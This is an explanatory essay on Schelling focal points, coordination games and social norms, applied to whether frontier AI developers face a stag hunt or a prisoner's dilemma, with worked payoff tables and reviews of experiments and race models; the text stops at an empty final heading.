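# Focal points and self-sustaining norms for coordinating AI development

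## What kind of problem can a shared expectation solve?

A focal point, or Schelling point, is an option people converge on because each expects the others to find it the obvious one. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. Two strangers who have to meet in a city but cannot talk beforehand may both go to its best-known landmark, even though any other spot would work if both went there.

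Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models, may all prefer a slower and safer pace but race anyway because each expects the others to. If they could all see one conspicuous limit, and each came to expect the others to keep to it, they might hold back without a treaty or a regulator. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on the kind of problem the developers face. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions, has names for the main kinds.

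### Three small games

A game in this sense has players, options for each player, and a payoff for each player in every outcome. The payoff is a number for how much the player values that outcome, all things considered. A company's payoff would reflect its profit and any fear it has of an accident.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which nobody gains by changing their own choice alone. The Nobel Prize (2005) background paper on Schelling and Robert Aumann, who shared the economics prize that year, ranks it as the most central solution concept in game theory. The game theorist Roger Myerson explains its importance in *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria* (2004) by imagining a published forecast of what every player will do, which all the players believe. If the forecast is not a Nash equilibrium, at least one player would do better by departing from it, so believing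 the forecast would make it false. Rational players can therefore keep believing a forecast only if it is an equilibrium. But many games have several equilibria, and this reasoning doesn't determine which one the players should expect.

The simplest case is pure coordination. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), two people want to have dinner together and do not care where. In each table, A's payoff comes first in each cell.

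| | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes to Luigi's** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A goes to Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both players going to Luigi's is an equilibrium, and so is both going to Fabio's. The payoffs favour neither, so A should go wherever A expects B to go. This is a coordination game, meaning that it has several equilibria and each player does best by matching the other. If the two had different favourites but still preferred eating together to eating apart, both equilibria would remain, but the players would disagree about which to pick.

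The prisoner's dilemma is a much harsher game. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, gives it these payoffs:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A therefore does better by defecting whatever A expects B to do, and the same is true for B. In the only equilibrium, both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Being certain that B will cooperate doesn't help, because A can then count on getting 4 by defecting.

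The stag hunt lies between these two. Its name comes from a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* in which a hunter who should stay at his post to catch a deer runs off after a passing hare. The philosopher Brian Skyrms (2004) assigns payoffs to the story in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*. A hunter can catch a hare alone, for a payoff of 3. Catching a stag takes both hunters and gives each a payoff of 4.

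| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In a stag hunt, each hunter's best reply is to match the other's choice of stag or hare. A hunter who is sure the other will hunt stag gives up nothing by cooperating, which is the main difference from the prisoner's dilemma. The obstacle is strategic uncertainty, or doubt about what the other player will do rather than about the facts.

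### A stag hunt between two AI developers

The players are now two AI developers. Each can race by developing capabilities as fast as possible, or hold back by keeping to a shared limit that it could exceed. The payoffs are invented and may not resemble those in the real race.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 7 |
| **A races** | 7, 0 | 4, 4 |

If both hold back, neither gains by racing alone, since that would bring 7 instead of 10. Stopping alone when both are racing doesn't help either, since it would bring 0 instead of 4. So there are two equilibria, and the developers can stay in the worse one indefinitely while each acts sensibly given what the other is doing. Each races because it expects its rival to, even though it would rather the rival held back, which would bring it 7 instead of 4.

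How sure does A have to be of B? Let *p* be the probability, in A's estimation, that B will hold back. Holding back then brings A an average of 10*p*, because it earns 10 if B holds back and nothing if B races. Racing brings 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*), which comes to 4 + 3*p*. Holding back is better when

10*p* > 4 + 3*p*, that is, when *p* > 4/7.

Restraint is the better choice for A only if A is more than 4/7 (about 57 percent) confident that the other developer will also show restraint. At exactly 4/7, both choices are equally good for A, and below that A should race even though it would much prefer joint restraint.

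The same threshold can be calculated from what a developer loses by abandoning each equilibrium alone. A developer that abandons joint restraint loses 3 (it gets 7 instead of 10), and one that abandons joint racing loses 4 (it gets 0 instead of 4). The confidence needed is the second loss divided by the sum of the two, 4/(3 + 4). Joint restraint is the payoff-dominant equilibrium because it gives both players more. Joint racing is the risk-dominant equilibrium, meaning the safer choice for a player unsure what the other will do. A developer that has no idea what its rival will do, and so puts the chances at fifty-fifty, expects 5 from holding back and 5.5 from racing. The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced risk dominance in 1988 as a rule for predicting which equilibrium people will reach.

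Much hangs on a single number in the table, the payoff from racing alone. Changing it and leaving the other three as they are gives the following:

| Payoff from racing alone | Loss from abandoning joint restraint | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 44% |
| 7 | 3 | 57% |
| 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 11 | none (a gain of 1) | no amount is enough |

At 5, restraint is risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant, and a developer with no idea what its rival will do should hold back. At 9, both holding back is still an equilibrium, but reaching it takes a good deal of trust. At 11, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

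Experiments suggest that the size of the threshold matters more than which side of one half it falls on. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled eight earlier stag hunt experiments with 970 subjects and then ran a new one. They describe each game by its basin of attraction, the highest probability of the other player choosing hare at which stag is still worth choosing. For the two developers, that is 3/7, or 43 percent. The larger the basin, the more people chose stag. But risk dominance was neither necessary nor sufficient for a majority to choose it, and in the pooled games with basins between 10 and 50 percent, the share choosing stag by the eighth round ranged from 0 to 90 percent. The developers' game has a basin in that range, so its payoffs alone are a poor guide to what two real players would do, and whatever else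 shapes their expectations could matter a lot.

### What a focal point can change

Myerson gives an example of a problem that a shared expectation can solve. A group of strangers wearing name tags sit in a circle, and each secretly writes down one player's name. If all the names match, everyone gets $100 and the person named gets $200. Otherwise, nobody gets anything. There are as many good equilibria as there are players, and no obvious way to choose among them. Then somebody walks in, puts a shiny crown on one player's head, and leaves. The players may well all write that player's name. The prizes stay the same, and the crown changes only what each player expects the others to write. That is enough because each player's best choice depends on what they expect the others to write.

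Myerson then changes the prizes so that each player gets $100 every time anybody writes that player's own name. The only equilibrium is for all of them to write their own names, and no crown, "no matter how big and shiny", will change that. A focal point changes beliefs but not payoffs, so it can help only where the outcome people want is already an equilibrium. If the payoff from racing alone is 7, a conspicuous limit could raise each developer's confidence in the other from 40 percent to 70 percent, and both would then hold back out of self-interest. If the payoff is 11, the same limit has no effect, even with the same publicity and signatures.

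Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite (2016) argue in *Laws and Authority* that legal penalties also depend on shared expectations, because a law does not change what anyone is physically able to do. A tax law works because taxpayers expect officials to pursue them, and the officials act because they expect trouble if they do not. Connecticut long had a law against the sale and use of contraceptives, but shops sold them openly because nobody expected anyone to enforce it. On this account, an enforced rule is itself an equilibrium in a larger game that includes judges and jailers. The line between enforced and unenforced rules is therefore less sharp than it looks, but it still matters, because a developer that expects a court to fine it faces different payoffs from one that expects only a rival's annoyance. Mailath and colleagues acknowledge that people may also feel guilty about breaking a law,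 and so value the outcome differently, but they leave this out of their analysis.

For any of this to work, the players need to know something about each other's knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* gives the example of students who each arrive at class knowing that the instructor will be late. This is mutual knowledge, but each student may still suppose that the others don't know. If someone announces it to the whole room, it becomes common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. These further layers matter in a stag hunt because developer A holds back only if it expects B to, and B holds back only if it expects A to, so A has to consider what B thinks A will do. A crown that everyone sees everyone else seeing settles all the layers at once, while a private memo to each player might not.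 How much of this people need is disputed. The philosopher David Lewis made common knowledge part of his definition of a convention in 1969. Binmore (2008), in *Do Conventions Need to Be Common Knowledge?*, objects that almost nothing can become common knowledge in a large society, and Bicchieri holds that once a convention is running, expectations about what others will do are enough to sustain it. Binmore's objection has less force for frontier developers than for a whole society, because they are few and watch one another closely.

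### From a focal point to a norm

A focal point helps people settle on one of several equilibria at the moment they choose. If they keep choosing the same way afterwards, they have a convention, which is a regularity they follow because they expect others to, even though another would also have worked. Driving on the right is the usual example. People don't need a sense of duty to follow a convention, since anyone who departs from it mostly hurts themselves.

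A social norm also involves duty. It is a rule that people prefer to follow if they believe that others follow it and that others think they should. Bicchieri uses the stag hunt to show how a convention can turn into a norm. If one hunter leaves to chase a hare, the others get nothing, so they start to blame deserters and perhaps to punish them. Staying at one's post then becomes something hunters owe each other.

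Unlike a focal point, a norm can also change how people rank the outcomes of a prisoner's dilemma. In Bicchieri's account, someone who has internalized a norm of cooperation likes joint cooperation best, joint defection second, and cheating a cooperator third. When two such people meet, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game in which joint cooperation is an equilibrium. The change lasts only as long as each believes that enough others are keeping the norm, and someone who sees defections goes back to playing the original game. This fits experiments on repeated games of this type, in which cooperation starts high and drops steeply once a few players defect. A newly proposed limit on AI cannot yet change preferences in this way. It is at most a focal point, and a sense of obligation to keep it may or may not develop later.

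One more distinction concerns how long a norm lasts. A norm is self-enforcing if nobody gains by breaking it while the others keep it, with no outside authority needed. Any Nash equilibrium meets that test, including joint restraint in the developers' game. A norm is self-sustaining if it also survives mistakes, newcomers and changed circumstances, which is a good deal more to ask. (Usage varies here, and Bicchieri calls a convention self-sustaining when it is merely self-enforcing.)

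Skyrms shows that a self-enforcing practice can still be rare in the long run. In his model, hunters in a large population meet in random pairs and copy whichever strategy has been earning the highest payoff. With his payoffs, stag hunting spreads if more than 75 percent of them already hunt stag, and dies out if fewer do. If people occasionally err or experiment, a run of lapses by a quarter of the population is enough to tip everyone into hunting hare, whereas returning to stag requires three quarters to switch at roughly the same time. In the long run, the population spends nearly all of its time hunting hare, even though stag hunting is self-enforcing throughout. People have nonetheless hunted together since prehistory, and Skyrms looks for an explanation in who meets whom.

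The tipping point is lower for developers than for hunters, at 57 percent, but there are far fewer developers, so each lapse matters more. Suppose that each developer's payoff is the average over its dealings with every other. If one of four developers lapses, each of the rest still faces two rivals out of three that hold back, or 67 percent, and restraint remains the better choice. If one of three lapses, that share falls to one out of two, or 50 percent, and restraint is no longer the better choice. The requirement is stricter if a single racer spoils the outcome for everybody. With five developers acting independently, each would then have to be about 87 percent sure that each of the other four will hold back.

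## How does a focal point lead people to the same choice?

In Myerson's example, somebody walks in and puts a crown on one player's head. Most people with a coordination problem get no such help and have to find an obvious answer among the things they can all see or all know about. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, used informal puzzles to test how well people do this.

### Schelling's puzzles

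In the best-known puzzle, two strangers have to meet in a city. Schelling set it in New York and tried it on a group in New Haven, Connecticut. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and when he also asked for the exact minute, nearly all of them chose noon. The other puzzles were more abstract, but people won each one by giving the same answer.

| Puzzle | Answers |
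|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | 36 heads, 6 tails |
| Circle one of 7, 100, 13, 26, 99 and 555 | 37 of 41 circled one of the first three, with 7 just ahead of 100 |
| Tick one of 16 squares in a four-by-four grid | 24 of 41 ticked the upper left corner |
| Write any positive number | two-fifths wrote 1 |
| Name a sum of money, to keep if the answers match | 12 of 41 named $1,000,000 |
| Vote for the winner of a second ballot, after Robinson polled 29, Jones 28 and three others fewer | 20 of 22 voted for Robinson |

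These samples were small, and Schelling called them unscientific, but experimenters have since repeated such puzzles many times with real prizes. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) review this work in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* and conclude that people find focal points easily when every possible match pays everyone the same.

An option has to be unique as well as conspicuous. In another of Schelling's puzzles, two parachutists land in the same area with identical maps and must find each other. On a map with one house and many crossroads, all eleven people who chose the house would have met, while the four who chose crossroads picked four different ones. If the map had three similar houses, a player who went to one would have only a one-in-three chance of finding the partner there. The focal point also depends on who the players are. Ordinary people lost on a circular plain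 may head for its centre, but only mathematicians would expect to meet at the centre of gravity of an irregular one.

### Rivals who cannot talk

None of these players cared which answer they agreed on. Schelling then considered what he called tacit bargaining, in which the players want different outcomes and must settle on one without communicating. In the simplest version, A gets $3 and B gets $2 if both choose heads, and the prizes are reversed if both choose tails. If they choose differently, neither gets anything.

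Sixteen of the 22 people in A's position chose heads, as did 15 of the 22 in B's. Most Bs therefore chose the outcome that favored A. This was the better choice for them, because against those As, a B could expect about $1.45 on average by choosing heads and about $0.82 by choosing tails.

He also gave players a map and put them in command of opposing armies. Each player wanted as much territory as possible but preferred to avoid a battle, and had to draw the line their troops would occupy. Any overlap or sizeable gap between the two lines would lead to a battle. Fourteen players on each side drew their line along the river. The other fifteen drew fourteen different lines, so hardly any of them could have avoided a battle. The map also had several roads, but none stood out from the others.

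Schelling thought similar reasoning affects bargainers who can talk to each other. Each will usually accept less than they are asking for, and each knows this about the other, so a concession may only lead the other to expect more. A bargainer therefore needs a stopping place that gives a good answer to the question "If not here, where?" An army that retreats to a river can expect its enemy to believe it will make a stand there. If it stops a mile further back, the enemy has no reason to think it won't retreat again. Likewise, a negotiator who comes down from 60 percent can hold firm at 50, but at 49 looks likely to keep conceding. Differences of kind therefore make better stopping places than differences of degree, and Schelling thought this was important for limits in war.

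A focal point can be an unequal split. When Schelling asked how two players with incomes of $100 and $150 should share a $25 tax, 12 of 16 people proposed that the richer player pay $15 and the poorer one $10, in proportion to income. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most proposed an even split because the incomes no longer stood out among so many facts. He concluded that much of a negotiator's skill lies in choosing, before formal talks begin, which facts will be considered. An outsider's proposal can also create a focal point. In another problem, the loser and the finder of $16 could not agree on a reward, and a mediator suggested $11 for the loser and $5 for the finder. All 15 players given this problem wrote down the mediator's figures.

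### How do people find the obvious answer?

An option is salient if it stands out from the others. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, distinguish three ways salience could lead people to the same choice. Suppose two people have to write the same positive whole number. With primary salience, each writes whatever comes to mind first, perhaps a lucky 7, and they match only if the same number happens to occur to both. With secondary salience, each writes the number they think will come to the other's mind first. With Schelling salience, each looks for a rule that would give a single answer if both followed it. "Write a lucky number" is a poor rule because people have different lucky numbers, but "write the smallest number" gives only one answer, 1.

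Mehta and colleagues compared people who just had to pick an answer with people who won money by matching a partner. When asked for a number, the first group most often chose 7, while the second most often chose 1. Secondary salience would have led the second group to 7 as well, so at least some of them seem to have been looking for a good rule.

Economists have developed these ideas into two theories. The first, level-k reasoning, extends secondary salience. As Crawford (2008) explains in *Modeling Behavior in Novel Strategic Situations via Level-k Thinking*, the theory begins with an imaginary level-0 player who reacts to the game by instinct. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player chooses the best reply to level 1, and so on. If level-0 players tend to pick the salient option and all matches have the same payoff, players at every higher level will pick it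 too.

Real people don't seem to go far up this ladder. In an experiment that Crawford describes, 88 people each played 16 guessing games, earning more the closer their guess was to a set multiple of their partner's. For 43 of them, a single rule predicted the exact guess in at least seven games. That rule was level 1 for 20 people, level 2 for 12, level 3 for 3 and equilibrium play for 8.

Team reasoning, which the economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed, is closer to Schelling salience. A player who reasons this way asks "What should we do?", works out which combination of choices would be best for the pair, and carries out their own part of it, rather than predicting the partner's choice and responding to that.

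The theories usually predict the same choice, since whatever catches one person's eye is likely to catch the other's. They can predict different choices in a game with three unlabelled options. The players get 10 each if they both choose the first option or both choose the second, 9 each if they both choose the third, and nothing if their choices differ. Level-k players are instinctively drawn to the higher payoff, so they choose one of the two 10s, match about half the time and earn 5 on average. Players who reason as a team notice that they have no way to tell the 10s apart, so they both choose the third option and get 9 each. According to *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (2025), experiments with such games suggest that most people can reason either way, and that small details affect which they use.

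### What happens when the payoffs differ by ten cents?

The two theories also differ when players' interests conflict. Players who reason as a team should follow a salient label even if it favours one of them, because both do better if they match, but level-k players may not follow it.

*The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) tested this by having pairs of players choose X or Y without communicating. When both players got $5 for matching on either letter, most chose X. In the unequal versions, one player got slightly more for matching on X and the other got slightly more for matching on Y. The 2020 review by Isoni and colleagues gives the results, including how often two randomly drawn players would have matched.

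| Payoffs to the two players | Share choosing X | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 52% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 48% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 48% | 47% |

A ten-cent difference was enough to destroy the focal point. In all three unequal versions, the players would have done better by tossing coins and matching half the time.

Greed doesn't explain the ten-cent result, because there the players tended to choose the letter that favoured the other person. Level-k reasoning can explain it. Suppose that a level-0 player goes for the larger payoff with probability *q*, which is a little more than one half. A level-1 player who defers to the other's preference gets $5 with probability *q*. One who insists on the larger payoff, *L*, gets it with probability 1 − *q*. Deferring is better when

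5*q* > *L*(1 − *q*), that is, when *q* > *L*/(*L* + 5).

The threshold is 50.5 percent when *L* is $5.10, 54.5 percent when it is $6 and 66.7 percent when it is $10. If *q* is 52 percent, level-1 players will defer when the payoffs differ by ten cents but insist when they differ by a dollar, as Crawford and colleagues found. Players fail to coordinate if both defer or both insist. The deference has other possible explanations, and *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* raises the possibility that some players were sacrificing their own interest for the good of the pair.

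The letters X and Y have nothing to do with either player, which may be partly why they worked so badly. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013), in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, used a design that looks more like bargaining. Two players saw a grid with one player's base on the left and the other's on the right. Two discs lay on the grid, each worth a sum of money, and each player decided which to claim. Players received the value of the disc they claimed, unless both claimed the same one, in which case neither got anything. In some games, one disc lay near each base, which suggested an obvious division but gave neither player a right to either disc. In others, both discs were equally far from the two bases. The table gives the share of the available money that players could expect to collect.

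| Values of the two discs | One disc near each base | Discs equally far from both bases |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84% | 47% |
| 6 and 5 | 65% | 49% |
| 8 and 3 | 51% | 46% |
| 10 and 1 | 37% | 35% |

Closeness helped even when the players wanted different discs, as long as the difference was moderate. When the difference reached 10 versus 1, the effect had almost disappeared. People may have thought of a disc as belonging to the nearer player, whereas they would not associate the letter X with either player. If so, rivals with different interests will find it easier to agree on an arrangement that makes clear which part belongs to whom.

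The 2025 experiment used the same grids, but if both players claimed a disc, they lost only that disc and kept whatever else they had claimed alone. Claiming everything could then never reduce a player's own earnings, so anyone reasoning at level 1 or above should have done it. The 100 participants played 24 games each. The share who claimed everything ranged from 35 to 63 percent across games and exceeded half in only four. Most of the others claimed exactly one side of the most equal division available. This is evidence for team reasoning, but players gave up far less by holding back than rival companies would have to, because claiming a partner's share gained them nothing if the partner claimed it too.

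Parravano and Poulsen (2015) varied the stakes in games with labelled options, from a tenth of the usual payoffs to three times as much. Higher stakes led more players to choose the salient label when payoffs were equal, but made no difference when they were unequal. Hiding players' payoffs from each other doesn't solve the coordination problem either. In *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) found that players who knew only their own payoffs still let those payoffs influence their choices, although this could not help them coordinate.

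### Rivals who want different limits

Two AI developers might both prefer any shared limit to a race and still disagree about which limit to adopt. The leader might want a limit just above its newest model, while the follower might want one that gives it time to catch up. A memorable number is then a weak focal point, like the letter X in the experiments. Those experiments give little reason to think that the enormous stakes alone would help.

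In another game described in the 2020 review by Isoni and colleagues, the same player earned more wherever the two matched, so they had no reason to disagree about which match to choose. Even when one stood to get 17 and the other 4, these players coordinated better than players who wanted different matches. Inequality reduced coordination somewhat, but most of the reduction came from conflict over which match to choose. A limit could therefore favour one developer and still be easy to converge on, provided that the others don't prefer a different limit.

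AI companies are also in a better position to coordinate than most laboratory subjects, because they make decisions in groups and can talk to each other. In one experiment, pairs of people acting together chose the focal option more often than individuals did. In a 1993 experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues, each player wanted a different match, and one particular player got their preferred match in 19 percent of games. When that player could first send a non-binding message saying what they would choose, the figure rose to 96 percent. Making the first public proposal may therefore be a considerable advantage, but only if the other side doesn't make its own.

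Labels matter less when both sides can make offers. Isoni and colleagues gave players 90 seconds to bargain over the discs, with each player's claims visible to the other. The players' first priority was to leave no money unclaimed, and their second was to divide it as equally as possible. The position of the discs mainly affected who got the larger share when several divisions were equally good on those two counts. Labels therefore had a weaker role than Schelling expected. Developers who negotiate openly may favor a limit that seems efficient and fair over one that is easier to remember.

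More than one choice can seem fair, however. In a 1979 experiment by Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf, pairs of people bargained over how to divide 100 points. Each point gave its holder a one percent chance of winning a prize, and the two players' prizes could differ in value. When each player knew only their own prize, they commonly split the points evenly. When both knew both prizes, they often equalized their expected winnings instead. Developers with different amounts of hardware, talent and revenue could have the same trouble deciding what a limit should equalize.

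Coordination can also fail when there are two conspicuous answers. In a 1992 experiment by Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, two players held four aces between them, which were worth £10 together and nothing apart. Each player wrote down a claim, and both got what they had claimed if the total was no more than £10. When each held two aces, 95 percent claimed £5. When one held three and the other held one, only about half of the players in each position claimed £5. A third of those with one ace claimed £2.50, in line with their share of the cards, but only 12 percent of those with three claimed £7.50. Another 24 percent of those with three aces claimed £6, a round number between £5 and £7.50, which would have left a partner who claimed £5 with nothing.

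People from different places may not see the same answer as obvious. Schelling suspected that Grand Central was popular partly because his respondents lived in New Haven. In 2014, Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing tested the idea more directly by having players in the United States and India choose among three colours. If the players matched, one colour gave them equal payoffs and the other two gave them unequal payoffs. With no colour highlighted, the equal one was the most popular choice. When the experimenters drew attention to an unequal one, the Indian players were more likely to follow the prompt, while the Americans responded more strongly when the highlighted colour was the equal one. An American laboratory that proposes a limit to a foreign rival therefore can't assume that both will find the same limit obvious. A limit that both have already followed elsewhere would be a safer choice.

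## Is the AI race a coordination problem?

In the summer of 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called the AI companies' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma" because a joint slowdown could reduce the danger, while a lab that slowed down alone could lose out to its rivals. Both conditions also hold in a stag hunt. The two games differ in whether a lab would gain by racing while all the others held back, and the article doesn't address this. If a lab would gain, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma and a focal point can't help them.

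### How the risk of disaster changes the game

Suppose that two developers would earn the following if nothing went wrong. The numbers are invented.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 2, 14 |
| **A races** | 14, 2 | 6, 6 |

Each developer gets 4 more by racing, whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose racing can cause a disaster that wipes out all payoffs, including those of a developer that held back. The probability of disaster is *d*₁ if one developer races and *d*₂ if both do. Each average payoff is then the original payoff times the chance of avoiding disaster. If *d*₁ is 10 percent, for example, a lone racer gets 14 × 0.9 = 12.6 on average.

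| *d*₁ and *d*₂ | Both hold back | Racing alone | Left behind | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 10 | 12.6 | 1.8 | 4.8 | race, whatever the other does |
| 30% and 50% | 10 | 9.8 | 1.4 | 3 | do what the other does |
| 30% and 80% | 10 | 9.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 | hold back, whatever the other does |

With the lowest risks, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. With risks of 30 and 50 percent, it is a stag hunt. A developer loses only 0.2 by racing when its rival holds back, but loses 1.6 by holding back when its rival races. Holding back is therefore its better choice only if it is at least 1.6/(0.2 + 1.6), or about 89 percent, confident that its rival will too. With risks of 30 and 80 percent, holding back is best even if the rival races. A focal point matters only in the middle case, where a developer's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do.

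Racing alone becomes worse than joint restraint when 14(1 − *d*₁) falls below 10, which means *d*₁ exceeds 2/7, or about 29 percent. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, gives a general formula for this threshold. It is the gain from winning divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from disaster, both measured from joint restraint. Here that is 4/(4 + 10). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, any risk above 10 percent turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold drops to 1 percent.

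Above that line, the trust needed falls quickly as the risk rises. Suppose each racing project has the same, independent chance of causing a disaster. If that chance is 30 percent, a developer must be about 89 percent sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. At 40 percent, it must be only 38 percent sure, and at 50 percent, only 14 percent. A moderate change in beliefs about risk can therefore do as much to encourage restraint as a large gain in trust.

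If the risk of disaster is fairly low with one developer racing but very high with two, say 10 and 80 percent, each developer wants to be the only one racing. A developer that is confident its rival will hold back then has a reason to race, and a focal point could at most settle which of them does.

### Models in which everyone races

The earliest race model leaves no room for a focal point. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

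A team that trims its safety a little is a little more likely to win, but also a little more likely to cause a disaster if it does. Teams keep trimming until the two effects balance. If they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, this happens at a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that number is 1 or more. The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when *μ* is 2 and enmity is at its maximum of 1:

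| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge is harmful because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. Less enmity helps, and halving it lowers the 42 percent to 23 percent. More teams usually make things worse, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. Extra teams then make a strong winner more likely, and strong teams take fewer risks.

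Armstrong and colleagues derive one equilibrium for each state of knowledge, so there is no safer equilibrium for a focal point to pick out. They suggest agreements that would move teams away from this equilibrium, but each team would then gain by cheating. They also find that the danger can increase when teams know more about each other's capabilities. This is a problem for proposals to limit capability, since developers can hardly check such a limit without learning how capable their rivals are.

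Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, reaches a similar conclusion with a more general argument. Dasdan proves that universal acceleration is the only equilibrium of a one-shot game if each actor does better by accelerating whatever the others do, and if all of them would prefer universal restraint to universal acceleration. The case for applying this to AI is that an actor whose rivals hold back can gain a decisive lead by accelerating, while an actor whose rivals accelerate must keep up or be eliminated. A company that expects to win might prefer the race to restraint, which would break the second assumption. Dasdan replies that a catastrophe would hit the winner too, that nobody knows in advance who will win, and that a lead may not last.

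But the risk of catastrophe also reduces what an actor gains by accelerating alone. If the risk is large enough to make even the likely winner regret the race, it may also be large enough to make restraint an actor's best choice when the others are restrained, as a 30 percent risk does in the example above. Dasdan accepts that both comparisons must count the risks, and argues only that the two assumptions are plausible for AI. If no actor would gain by being the only one to abandon restraint, Dasdan treats the problem as an assurance game, another name for a stag hunt.

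### Models that allow for both games

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, simulate a population of developers who tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most. Developers who ignore safety work faster, but may suffer a setback that costs them everything. If the final prize is near and much larger than any income along the way, the outcome depends almost entirely on the extra speed and the probability of a setback. When unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast, the model's payoffs imply the following:

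| Probability of a setback | Kind of game |
|---|---|
| Below 33% | all do better if all race |
| 33% to 67% | prisoner's dilemma |
| 67% to 78% | stag hunt, with racing risk-dominant |
| Above 78% | stag hunt, with safety risk-dominant |

Han and colleagues treat all risks between 33 and 78 percent as one "dilemma zone", where safety would be better for everyone but racing spreads, and they recommend regulation there. Within that zone, a focal point could help only above 67 percent. As more developers join each race, the zone grows until it includes all the higher risks, because at least one developer is more likely to ignore safety and win.

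Restraint isn't always desirable in this model. Below 33 percent, racing is better for everyone, and if the prize is very distant, developers may take fewer risks than would be best for society. The pattern of competition also matters. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) found much less unsafe development when a few developers had many rivals and most had few, but almost no difference when developers were arranged in a regular grid.

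Other models concern states and allow a catastrophe to be far worse than losing the race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two states choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, and a winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, the paper's formulas imply that racing is the only equilibrium if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, pausing is best whatever the rival does. In between, the game is a stag hunt. When one state has a clear lead, it may also pause because it is likely to win anyway, while the other state races to catch up.

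*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the dangers of superintelligence make the race a "trust dilemma", again a stag hunt. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also concludes that adding cumulative risks to a race model could create conditions for cooperation. The models therefore differ less on strategy than on how likely and how bad a disaster would be.

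### What the payoffs depend on

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at OpenAI, name five factors that favour cooperation between AI companies:

- more confidence that the others will cooperate
- larger gains if everyone cooperates
- smaller losses for a company that cooperates alone
- smaller gains for a company that defects alone
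- larger losses if everyone defects

They use "cooperation" to mean maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety and responsible development, so companies can cooperate on this and still compete on everything else. A focal point directly affects only the first factor. The risk of disaster affects the others, though not always helpfully. A higher *d*₁ makes racing alone less attractive, but it also leaves a developer that held back worse off.

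Askell and colleagues say that a race to the bottom on safety has a single, bad equilibrium. They also say that repeated dealings can make a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt, because companies can reward cooperation and retaliate against defection. Developers do face this choice again with each new model, and Fudenberg and Koh study these repeated decisions in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026).

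Askell and colleagues argue that drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety because regulators, courts and customers already make it expensive to sell unsafe products. They expect these pressures to be weaker for AI, because customers can't easily judge how safe a system is, much of the harm may fall on outsiders, and a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets. The example with *d*₁ and *d*₂ is therefore optimistic, since it assumes that a developer loses everything in a disaster. A developer that expects to bear only part of the loss may still be in a prisoner's dilemma at levels of risk that would otherwise produce a stag hunt.

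### What if rivals disagree about the risk?

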